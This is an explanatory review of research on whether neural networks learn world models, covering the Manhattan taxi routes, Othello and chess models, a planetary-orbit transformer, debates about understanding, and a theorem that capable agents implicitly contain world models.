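All three models do very well on the older tests, shown in the first two columns of figures. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. The models' scores differ widely on the new measures, and even the random-walk model fails the compression test half the time.

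The exact scores depend on the probability threshold, which Balogh and Jelasity (2026) criticize as ad hoc in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. With a threshold of 10%, the random-walk model's compression score falls from the headline 0.50 to 0.16. With a threshold of one in 10,000, it rises to 0.79, while distinction precision and recall stay at 0.97 or above. At one in a million, compression is nearly perfect but distinction recall falls to 0.11. No threshold that the researchers tried gives a perfect model, and the random-walk model remains the best overall, but its headline score does not measure the fraction of Manhattan it has learned.

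Distinction recall is also a slightly unfair test of the shortest-path models, which score low on it. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so it would reject many legal continuations even with a flawless map. Poor compression is stronger evidence of a faulty map, because the best route from an intersection to the destination does not depend on how the taxi got there.

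### Drawing the map

To make the errors visible, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. They generated routes for 6,400 pairs of intersections and fed them to an algorithm that interprets them charitably. It starts with the real intersections and adds real streets for as long as a route follows them. When a route takes a turn that doesn't exist, the algorithm adds a false street there, choosing the one that keeps the rest of the route valid for longest. It limits how long an added street can be and how many streets can meet at one intersection.

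The map reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes includes streets labelled "northwest" that run east, and others that would need flyovers across several blocks. To test whether the model could have the right map but make occasional random mistakes in writing out the turns, the researchers took correct routes and relabelled turns at random, at the same rate as the model's errors. The map reconstructed from these corrupted routes was much closer to the real one. The model's errors are therefore not random mistakes, although this does not yet establish that they come from a wrong map.

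### Detours

In another test, a program sometimes replaced the model's turn with a different legal one that kept the destination within reach. With a 1% chance of a random detour at each turn, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model's share was still 99% at the 1% rate, and 74% when the program replaced three turns out of four.

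The fall to 69% is worse than it sounds, because most rides would have met no detour. Rides in the shortest-path data average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 32% of rides (1 − 0.99³⁸) would meet at least one. About 31% failed. This rough calculation suggests that one detour was usually enough to ruin a ride. As with the rusted compass, the directions were right but would not have been if the taxi had been somewhere slightly different.

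Quanta Magazine raises the objection that a model doesn't need a coherent map if a large enough collection of rules of thumb can produce nearly perfect directions. It answers that a coherent map makes the model more robust, and cites the detours. It describes these as blocked streets, though the study overrode individual turns. The objection seems right for a taxi that never leaves its route, and on the pragmatist view of world models, the model may not be missing anything.

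But people who rely on a model rarely know in advance that conditions will stay the same, and next-turn accuracy could not have warned them, since it was about 100% for the model that survived detours and for the models that didn't. The objection also has no force for scientists who train models on proteins or genes in the hope of learning how those domains work. Good predictions from an incoherent model would teach them little. (Members of the same group later tested for this more directly by fine-tuning models on new tasks, as MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) reports.)

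### A good map and a lost taxi

Vafa and colleagues judged the models by their output. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same random-walk model and found a map that was mostly right.

The researchers averaged the model's activations over many visits to each intersection to get a direction for each one, then tested whether the model used these directions. Suppose corner X is one move south of the destination and corner T is one move west of it. The taxi drives to X, where the correct move is north. The researchers then subtract the direction for X from the activations and add the direction for T. In 93% of 200 such cases, the model chose the move that would be correct from T. It never did so without the edit, and it did so 8% of the time when the edit used the directions of random intersections.

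The model also represented the streets. Probes could predict which intersection each legal turn would lead to, with 89% accuracy at intersections they had not been trained on. The model represented the bearing to the destination separately. When the researchers removed that representation, over 99% of moves were still legal, but the taxi reached 23% of distant destinations, down from 94%.

The impossible streets appear because the model can confuse one intersection with another. It has to represent more than 4,500 intersections in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and it mostly uses about 244 of those dimensions. The directions that represent different intersections therefore overlap, which is known as superposition. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the signal for another can be stronger, and the model picks a turn that exists at that other intersection. The reconstruction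 algorithm places the taxi where its previous turns lead, so it records the turn as a street that doesn't exist.

The signal is weakest when a ride has lasted at least 60 moves and has at least 20 left. Such positions make up 0.1% of the training data. When the researchers generated routes between distant points, as in the map reconstruction, these positions made up 5.4% of the total and accounted for 57% of the rides that left the map.

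Intersections with the same legal turns also tend to have similar directions. Confusing two of them often doesn't affect whether the next move is legal, because the same turns are legal at both. Next-turn accuracy is therefore least sensitive to the confusions a model is most likely to make, which is another reason it makes the model look better than it is.

These errors are a clearer case of misrepresentation than Othello-GPT's illegal moves. When Beckmann and colleagues pushed the activations towards a wrong intersection, up to 48% of the model's next moves were illegal at the taxi's true position. All of those illegal moves were legal at the wrong intersection, so the model was applying correct street knowledge to the wrong place. When the model made illegal moves without interference, a wrong intersection had the strongest signal in about 53% of cases. In another 24%, the right intersection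 had the strongest signal, but weaker signals for other intersections still led the model to choose an illegal move.

Beckmann and colleagues inspected 94 pairs of routes that failed the compression test. In every pair, the activations identified the correct shared corner at the end of both routes, and the error came later, somewhere in the long continuation. The model had recognised that the two routes led to the same place, which is what the test was supposed to measure, so a compression failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model missed this.

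To test how much of the failure comes from the model losing track of its location, the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct corner after every move. Compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success with frequent adversarial detours rose from 63% to 72%, but many failures remained. There is strong evidence that this model contains a faithful map, but the claim that poor localisation explains its errors is only partly established.

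The original finding of an incoherent map still holds for the shortest-path models. The same method could reliably read off only 13% of intersections (17% with noisy paths). Moving the taxi by editing activations worked in about 27% to 32% of cases, compared with over 80% in models trained on random walks. Yet Vafa and colleagues' probe had found the current intersection more than 90% of the time in these same models, which suggests that the information was present but the models made little use of it. The models did have a working compass, which partly explains how they could give such good directions with so poor a map.

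### Why aimless driving teaches more

A shortest route never includes a turn away from the destination. If no ride to the airport turns left at some corner, there may be no street on the left, or the street may just be a bad way to get to the airport, and there is no way to tell which from the data. Balogh and Jelasity make the same point about chess, that training on good games can't teach a model to distinguish illegal moves from merely bad ones. A random walk eventually takes every exit from every corner, so a model trained on random walks has to allow for all of them, as with the random Othello games.

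The random-walk model also had far more data than the shortest-path model, but this is unlikely to explain the difference. The model trained on noisy shortest paths was the same size as the random-walk model and processed more tokens in training, about 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion, counting repeats, yet its compression score was 0.05.

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in two versions of Othello-GPT. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 for distinction precision and recall. The model trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall. When a program replaced one move in ten with a random legal move, 97% of the random-game model's games remained valid, compared with 5% of the championship model's. The amount of training data is a more serious rival explanation here, because there were far more random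 games than championship ones.

Experiments with chess show that training on random data does not guarantee that a model learns the rules. Balogh and Jelasity built an opponent that always plays legally but chooses the move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. It succeeded in 97% of games against a model trained on 10 million random games, but in only about 39% against a model trained on 16 million human games. The human games seemed to have taught the model more, but the test games began with openings from the training data. When they began with 60 random moves instead, the figure for the model trained on human games rose to 86%. Training on many good games had apparently kept the model in familiar positions, where it seldom revealed its ignorance of the rules. Even so, the model trained on random games did worse.

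The chess models do not seem to have failed in the way the taxi model did. Another opponent in Balogh and Jelasity's tests chose moves to make a probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. For models trained on the large datasets, under 20% of the illegal moves they then made would have been legal on the board that the probe read, so most of these errors did not come from playing correctly on a wrong board.

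Training methods matter as well as data. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, went through the random walks six times where Vafa and colleagues had gone through them once. With a smaller network and ordinary training, compression reached 0.65, and 85% of routes survived random detours at three turns in four. They then added a second task, in which the network's current internal state and the next token had to be enough to predict its next internal state. This rewards a network for compressing the past into something like a belief state, instead of looking up old turns as needed. Compression rose to 0.71 and detour survival to 95%. (Training a network to predict several turns ahead gave the same detour result, with no gain in compression.)

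### Language models, then and now

Vafa and colleagues also tested 2024 chatbots with a puzzle about seating three people in three chairs. The state is the set of arrangements that the clues so far permit. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21. The score was low because, when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, GPT-4 would often accept a further clue after one set and reject it after the other. Scores for the eight models ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. These models are now long out of date, and the result is mainly useful as an early warning that a model can solve a puzzle without keeping track of its state.

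The measures require a known automaton to compare a model with. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) argues that the measures do not apply to open-ended tasks, which have no single correct answer. More recent tests of state tracking therefore also use artificial systems.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on automata of increasing difficulty. All four did well on the easier kinds, which include systems that never return to a state they have left, like the stacking game. On harder kinds, such as a cup-shuffling trick where every swap affects the final position, accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. These problems are much longer than a seating plan for three, so models have improved a lot since 2024, but they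 still lose track of the state.

*EnvSimBench* (2026) gives a model the current state of a simulated environment, an action, and the code that carries out the action. The model must predict both the feedback a user would see and the new state. When the action changed the state, GPT-5.4 got the feedback right 76% of the time and the state 23% of the time. Four of the other six models had a similar gap, and two did badly at both. All seven ran with their reasoning modes off, which probably lowered the scores, since working through the code step by step is the obvious way to find the new state.

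## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the law of gravity

Manhattan's streets follow no simple rule, so a model has to learn most of them one by one. But one short law describes how all the planets move, and a model that found it could answer many questions besides the one it was trained on.

Johannes Kepler worked out in the seventeenth century that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict its position very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues that Newton's main contribution was compression rather than accuracy, since a single law explained orbits, falling apples and tides. Newton's law can also be used to predict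 the effects of changes that nobody has observed, which can't be worked out from the shape of an orbit alone. Suppose half of the sun's mass M vanished while a planet was moving in a circle. The planet's speed satisfies v² = GM/r, and the speed needed to escape from the lighter sun satisfies v² = 2G(M/2)/r, which is the same, so the planet would escape.

### Ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), including three of the researchers behind the taxi study, tested whether a transformer that could predict orbits had also learned the law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999, meaning that its predictions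 accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

The simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the sun's. The orbits in the training data are therefore perfect ellipses, and Kepler's and Newton's descriptions fit them equally well. Vafa told MIT that the question was whether AI has already made the leap from good predictions to world models, not whether it can.

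### The inductive bias probe

Since accurate predictions cannot separate the two descriptions, Vafa and colleagues looked at how the network learned new tasks. They called their method an inductive bias probe. The toy train with four stations, which starts at station 1, shows how it works:

1. Choose at random which stations have a lamp, say 2 and 3.
2. Give the network a small set of journeys, each labelled "lamp" or "no lamp" according to where it ends, and train it a little further on them. This further training is called fine-tuning.
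3. Ask the fine-tuned network about other journeys. "Forward, forward" and "forward, stay, forward" both end at station 3, so they should get the same answer.
4. Go back to the original network, choose new lamps at random, and repeat. The study used 100 rounds.
5. Compare the answers for pairs of journeys across all the rounds.

The probe checks whether the network's answers are consistent, not whether they are right. If no journey in the small set ended at station 4, nobody could tell whether that station has a lamp, but a network that has learned the track should still give the same answer for every journey that ends there.

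This yields two measures, one for respecting state (R-IB) and one for distinguishing state (D-IB):

R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

A network has to do well on both measures, as with compression and distinction in the taxi study. Even a perfect network will give two different stations the same answer half the time, because the lamps are random. The researchers therefore rescaled both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

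This method's measures use only whether two boards are the same or different. Unlike a linear probe, the method therefore does not depend on how a network encodes the state, such as whether it represents Othello discs as "black" or as "mine".

For the orbits, the state consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities. Two moments rarely have exactly the same state, so Vafa and colleagues used labels that varied smoothly with the state and checked whether similar states led to similar answers. They compared the network with a simple learner that received the true state. The network did badly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

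### Five formulas for gravity

The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. When they gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test, with 10,000 simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula for the network's answers in each of five samples. Two of them were

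F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when it was applied to the learner that had the true state.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five formulas are good evidence that the network's answers did not follow Newton's law, but they seem to be poor evidence that the answers followed five other laws. No planet in the simulations has more than a thousandth of the sun's mass, so if m₁ is in solar masses, 2.19 m₁ is almost zero and its cosine is almost 1. The first formula then gives about 0.54 for every planet at every distance, which means the search that produced it found almost nothing to fit.

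An easier version, with only two bodies per system and more similar masses, gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ. This is also wrong, though the force does get weaker with distance. In a small side test, three chatbots from 2025 that are now well out of date (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given a planet's positions and ten force values, without being told that the values were forces. They mostly failed to fill in the remaining values.

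### Boards with the same legal moves

The probe is easier to interpret when the states can be counted. In one such test, a token moves along a row of up to five positions, and a network reads a list of its steps (left, right or stay). With five positions, all five kinds of network that Vafa and colleagues trained always predicted a legal next step. But the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a fixed-size memory after each input, did better, scoring 0.78 and 0.92.

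A transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.70 and 0.62, while the same transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to play legally appeared to make it worse. Yet the trained model had clearly learned something useful about the board, because when the researchers fine-tuned both to report which colour had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, against 75% for the other.

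One possible reason for the mismatch is that the probe gives every board an arbitrary label. Two boards that differ by a single disc have unrelated labels, but a network that represents the board square by square, as Othello-GPT does, will treat them as similar. Its score for distinguishing state would be lower even if it represented every square correctly, but such a representation makes it easy to count discs. Across different kinds of network, a combined probe score correlated with success on three tasks of this sort, though the correlations ranged from about 0.46 to 0.97.

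Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together boards with the same legal next moves. To test this, they calculated the distinguishing score separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The transformer scored 0.46 on the first group and 0.63 on the second, and the other four kinds of network showed the same pattern. When they fine-tuned another network to write out the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

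This makes sense because a network is trained to get the next move right at each step, and details that don't affect that move only matter later. The taxi model also gave similar directions to intersections with the same turns. But boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways, which could explain part of the gap. The row of positions has the same problem, because positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same steps but are also closer together, at 1.3 steps apart on average compared with 2.3 for the other pairs.

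### How a shorter memory led to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed because of how it was built. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours, about two million kilometres apart, but the network starts with an unrelated list of random numbers for each and has to learn from the orbits that they are close.

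It learned this only roughly. Linear probes recovered the coordinates from the trained tokens' lists of numbers with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit redrawn from those lists turned into four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a network cannot work out the distance to the sun or the force. In a simpler experiment, with a point swinging along a line, the error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15,

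where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. To double the number of bins without making the map worse, one needs 2^(1.33/1.15), or about 2.2, times as much data.

Still, the original network predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have recovered them well enough to do that, perhaps in its later layers or in a form that a linear probe misses. The bins made the force harder to learn, but the network may still have been able to compute it.

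Using the coordinates as plain numbers avoids the bins but lets errors build up. Each predicted position becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. Agents that plan with a learned model have the same problem. Bins help because they round every prediction to one of a limited set of values. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to continue from slightly wrong ones. With the right amount of noise, plain numbers gave better predictions than tokens for every amount of data they tried.

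The remaining difference was memory. A network that saw 100 past positions did not represent the force accurately, even with plain numbers. Newton's mechanics needs only two positions, because

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t)/|r(t)|³ × Δt².

Here r(t) is the planet's position relative to the sun, and Δt is the time between observations. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term shifts it towards the sun. For example, on a circular orbit with radius 1, GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, a planet might move from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity reduces the first coordinate by 0.040, so the prediction is (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

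Liu and colleagues therefore trained networks with different memory lengths and used linear probes to look for the force and the ellipse's dimensions and orientation.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse | Long-range prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

The network resembled Newton's account when its memory was short, and shifted gradually towards Kepler's as its memory increased. The short-memory network had the more precise force but made worse predictions, because the long-memory network fitted a curve to many points, which made it less sensitive to an error in any one of them.

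This result is striking but has two limitations. Liu and colleagues chose a memory of two because they already knew Newton's mechanics, and a scientist looking for an unknown law would not know how short to make it. All their simulated suns had the same mass, so the network could learn how the force changes with distance but not how it depends on mass. They speculate that a Newtonian network would handle situations unlike its training data better, but they did not test this.

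### Is the force used?

The formula above also shows why finding the force's horizontal and vertical components with a linear probe is weaker evidence than it looks. Rearranging the formula gives the force from three positions, two in the input and one in the output, by addition and subtraction. A linear probe can therefore find these components in any network that represents the three positions linearly, even if the network predicted the next position without using the force. The probes also recovered the strength of the force, which is better evidence because it is not a simple sum of positions.

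Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, defend the kind of network that Vafa and colleagues had tested. They repeated the experiment with a 109-million-parameter transformer and fitted a linear probe to its activations without changing the network. In 50 tests on unfamiliar systems, the probe's force predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true forces. After fine-tuning like that of Vafa and colleagues, the correlation was 0.05. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network predicted a force in roughly the opposite direction. The deeper layers had changed the most, and speed and distance had become harder to read from those layers.

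Internò and colleagues conclude that the original test erased the knowledge it was supposed to measure. They blame narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That could explain the failure in our solar system, which has only one star. But the larger test by Vafa and colleagues used stars of many masses and still gave nonsensical results.

The claim that the untouched network contains Newton's law is also too strong. The probe did poorly on Venus, with a correlation of about 0.4, and was off by about 70% on the size of the force on Uranus. The best formula for its output had a 1/r² term and an extra sine term. A simpler candidate was 1/(1/r + 1.16), which makes gravity grow stronger with distance.

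The two findings are compatible, because a network can contain information about the force and still fail to use it when fine-tuned for a new task. Vafa and colleagues tested performance on a new task. Their result holds for the fine-tuning they used, but it does not show that the original network contained nothing about gravity. Fine-tuning can also make it seem that a network already knew something it had not learned. In a supernova simulation that the original networks predicted badly, Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced the error in estimating energy from about 140% to 18%, apparently by teaching the network something new.

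A network may not use information that a probe can read from it, as with the shallow Othello networks. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a network to predict the motion of a pendulum and could read the pendulum's energy perfectly from the network's activations (R² = 1.00). They replaced the energy reading with one from a different swing and ran the network one step further. The correlation between the change in energy and the change in the prediction was −0.01, so the network's next prediction did not depend on the energy. When they trained a new output on the same activations to report how high the pendulum would swing, the correlation was 0.97. In a planetary system, they could read the energy with an R² of 0.80, but the network again did not use it to predict the next position.

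Whether a network uses a quantity it represents matters outside the training data. Liao and Cao compared twelve networks on a task with a misleading shortcut. The relevant quantity could be read perfectly from all twelve, but six relied on the shortcut, and their accuracy averaged 14% when it stopped working. The other six were right every time. A measure of each network's use of the quantity predicted which ones would fail, but readability could not because it was the same in all twelve.

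However, a network that has a pendulum's position and speed can predict what comes next without using its energy, but not without the effect of gravity. Liao and Cao's result therefore doesn't show that the force in the short-memory network is unused. The obvious test is to increase the force in the activations and see whether the planet's path bends more. This kind of test worked for Othello, but neither Liu and colleagues nor Internò and colleagues ran it.

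### Which model is right?

For one planet and a fixed sun, the ellipse and the force law imply exactly the same positions, so no amount of such data can favour either. This is underdetermination, as with the sequence 1, 2, 4, except that further terms of the sequence could rule out one of its rules. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, whether a network represented the ellipse or the force law more precisely depended on the length of its memory.

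Different data could distinguish a model that has learned the law of gravity from one that has only learned to fit ellipses. If planets pull on each other noticeably, or a spacecraft fires its engine, the path is no longer a fixed ellipse. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 by using Newton's law to work out where an unseen planet must be to pull Uranus off its predicted path. The simulations that Vafa and colleagues used did not include this kind of evidence.

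Which model is better therefore depends on its use. The ellipse is better for predicting where Mars will be in ten years from a long and slightly noisy record of its positions, but planning a flight to Mars requires a model of the gravitational force. On the pragmatist view in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, both are good models. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues instead that models of the physical world should put understanding first, with prediction serving it. That seems right when people will use a model to choose actions, but they may have to accept worse forecasts.

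A network that represents a planet's elliptical orbit correctly does not misrepresent gravity. It was trained to predict positions, and it does so accurately. It goes wrong only when it is used to predict forces, and even then it may have no settled representation of force to correct. It arguably has some knowledge of orbits, since its predictions are accurate for solar systems it has never encountered, but that knowledge does not include what would happen if something disturbed the planets.

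The Transmitter argues that explanations matter even when predictions are good, because explanations carry over to new problems in a way that predictions often don't. For example, a model that only predicts points of light in the sky could not be used to send a rocket to the moon. The Transmitter also considers whether good predictions might be enough, and gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well without giving biologists a theory they can reason with. The public pays for science mostly because of its benefits, and may not care whether a new drug came from understanding or from prediction alone.

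### Dominoes, proofs and Bohr's atom

Even Newton's account might not be enough for understanding. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that a system could track every state of the world, and the rules for how states change, and still not understand the world as people do. They object to treating a world model as proof of understanding, as the AI researcher Andrew Ng did when he took Othello-GPT as evidence that language models understand the world to some extent. They don't deny that AI can understand things.

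One of their examples is a computer that Douglas Hofstadter imagined building out of dominoes, which spring back up after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, someone lines up 641 dominoes in an input track and tips the first one. If the machine finds a divisor, a wave of falling dominoes runs down a "divisor" track. With 641, nothing on that track falls. The explanation we want is that 641 is prime, although someone who tracked every domino could also explain it by saying that the neighbouring dominoes didn't fall either, and trace that back through the whole machine.

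They make a similar point about proofs, drawing on Henri Poincaré's distinction between checking each step and understanding why the steps come in that order. Their hardest case is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For 13, the proof considers the triples (x, y, z) of positive whole numbers for which x² + 4yz = 13. There are three: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Swapping y and z exchanges the first two and leaves the last unchanged, because its y and z are equal, so 13 = 3² + 2². For larger primes, an ingenious rearrangement shows that the number of triples is always odd, so the swap must leave at least one unchanged. The steps are easy to check, but it is hard to see why anyone would have thought of them.

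Their last example comes from Karl Popper. Niels Bohr proposed in 1913 that electrons can occupy only certain orbits around an atom's nucleus and jump between them. According to Popper, someone who can picture the jumps does not understand the theory unless they also know what problem it was meant to solve. Bohr wanted to explain why atoms give off light only at certain sharp frequencies.

Gupta and Pruthi anticipate the reply that a world model could include "641 is prime" among its states. They answer that if anything can be a state, no failure could count against the claim that world models are enough for understanding. The reply would also be circular, because it builds the understanding into the states.

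This complaint is fair against a theorist who keeps adding states to save a theory, but much less convincing against a particular network, because experiments can show that the network lacks the state in question. No single position of a planet reveals the length of its ellipse, yet Liu and colleagues found that length in the network with a long memory and, less precisely, in the one with a short memory. They had not put it there, and the probes could have failed to find it. Researchers could probe a model of the domino computer for primality in the same way, then edit the model's representation of primality and see whether its predictions about the dominoes change.

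*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* suggests a test for which abstract states belong in a model. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in counting a pattern as real if it describes the data more briefly than a full list does and supports predictions that are much better than chance. Primality passes this test. The rule "The divisor track stays still when the input is prime" replaces an endless list of runs and gives the answer for 643 before anyone tips a domino. On this account, understanding comes in degrees, and neural networks often have it in fragments that each work locally but do not add up to one principle, which fits the orbit network well.

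The planets and the dominoes also make it doubtful that understanding always comes from the same level of description. People regard Newton's step-by-step account of planetary motion as deeper than a description of the orbit's overall shape, but a step-by-step account of the dominoes seems shallow, and the overall pattern explains the result. The difference lies in what would change the outcome. Rebuilding the domino machine with larger dominoes would leave the answer the same, while removing one domino from the input would change it, because 640 is not prime. A world model that can predict the effects of both changes has much of what the explanation provides.

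Gupta and Pruthi are right that tracking low-level states is not enough, but a world model could also contain the kind of compact principle that Beckmann and Queloz place at the top of their scale. Zagier's proof is the hardest case for this answer. A model that could work out what happens when a step is missing might identify the crucial step, since the proof fails without showing that the number of triples is odd. To explain why Zagier's idea was natural to try, if it was, the model would also need to know something about how mathematicians search for proofs.

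Bohr's atom is an easier case. A model of hydrogen that includes the electron's jumps but not the light they produce is incomplete. If it includes the energy lost in each jump, it can predict the sharp frequencies that Bohr set out to explain. It would not include the fact that these frequencies puzzled physicists in 1913, but their puzzlement had no effect on how hydrogen behaves.

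## The theorem that capable agents contain a world model

Unlike the orbit network, which only had to predict, an agent has to choose actions, and this may require more knowledge of how the world responds to them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent doesn't need this extra knowledge, because it can use the world itself as the best model and keep reacting to what it senses. Many later systems are "model-free", meaning that their designers did not give them a separate part that predicts the effects of actions.

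*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, an outsider can work out from its choices how its environment behaves. In at least this sense, such an agent must have a world model.

### The terms of the theorem

The environment has a finite set of states and at least two actions. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with a probability P that never changes. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always knows which state it is in. The toy train meets these conditions if the driver can read the station numbers.

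A goal is a condition that the agent must meet now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can also have several parts in sequence, such as "reach station 3, then return to station 1", and the number of parts is its *depth*. Goals can also offer alternatives. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, it has to weigh the chance of botching the repair against the chance of not finding an engineer.

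The agent is a *policy*, a fixed, deterministic rule that picks an action based on the goal and the history so far. Its failure rate, δ, is measured relative to the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve some goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it with probability at least 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small family of goals.

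The policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The estimate improves as the agent fails less or handles deeper goals. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent works or how it acquired its policy.

### Reading a probability from choices

Suppose the train's wheels slip so often that "forward" from station 2 reaches station 3 with a probability of only 0.7. An outsider who wants to find this number from the driver's choices can proceed as follows:

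1. Give the driver a goal with two alternatives. One is to press "forward" first and then, in ten tries at getting from station 2 to station 3, succeed *at most k times*. The other is to press "stay" first and then succeed *more than k times*. After each try, the driver brings the train back to station 2.
2. Note which button the driver presses first, since this commits the driver to one alternative. Ignore everything that happens afterwards.
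3. Repeat with different values of k, and find where the driver's choice changes.

The driver must press "forward" on every try, so skill cannot affect the number of successes. The first press is in effect a bet on how often the wheels will grip.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 |
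| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 8 |

A driver who always takes the better bet switches between k = 6 and k = 7. This happens only if the probability of success is between about 0.65 and 0.74. Richens and colleagues use either (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65 or 7/10 = 0.7 as the estimate, depending on which error bound they are proving. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces a complete model of the environment.

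Each try adds two links to the goal and the first press adds one, so a goal with ten tries has depth 21. For a perfect driver, the theorem guarantees an error of at most √(0.42/20), or about 0.14. With 1,000 tries, the limit falls to about 0.014.

An imperfect driver may not switch at exactly the right point. At k = 7, the worse bet wins 62% as often as the better one, so a driver with δ = 0.4 may take it and switch at k = 8 instead. At k = 8, the worse bet wins less than a fifth as often, so even this driver has to avoid it. With many tries, most of the bets are so lopsided that even a very unreliable agent's choices can be used to estimate the probability. At 1,000 tries and δ = 0.9, the estimate's error is guaranteed to be below 0.05.

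The procedure can miss rare events. Suppose each try has a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident. Over 1,000 tries, the chance of no accident is about 0.61, so a perfect agent bets on "at most 0", just as it would if accidents were impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can meet their standard without learning rare transitions, though these may be the ones that matter most for safety.

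They tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents trained on 500 to 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still worked well on average. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the mean error fell from 0.066 to 0.031 as the goals got deeper. For those trained on 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because the agents were wrong about the environment and deeper goals recovered their mistakes more precisely. All the agents planned with an explicit model, which the procedure had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that the extraction works, but not that model-free agents build models.

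### Agents that look one step ahead

The argument fails for an agent that cares only about the next state. A driver at station 2 who wants to be at station 3 after one press should choose "forward" whether it works with probability 0.7 or 0.07, because "stay" never works. The driver has to rank the buttons but does not need to know the probabilities.

Richens and colleagues prove that an outsider can learn nothing about any particular probability from such choices. Whatever the driver chooses would also be a best choice in a world where both buttons had the same effects, and in that world the probability of reaching station 3 could be anything from 0 to 1. Deeper goals avoid this problem because they have the driver repeat one transition many times, and success depends on how its frequency compares with a threshold that the outsider sets.

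### Reliable in places

The theorem assumes a single limit on the agent's failure rate across all goals up to a given depth. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent that responds only to the goal and the current state cannot stay within any such limit as goals get deeper without bound. Small shortfalls can compound. If an agent completes some step 99% as often as the best agent would, and a goal requires that step 500 times, it will succeed less than 1% as often.

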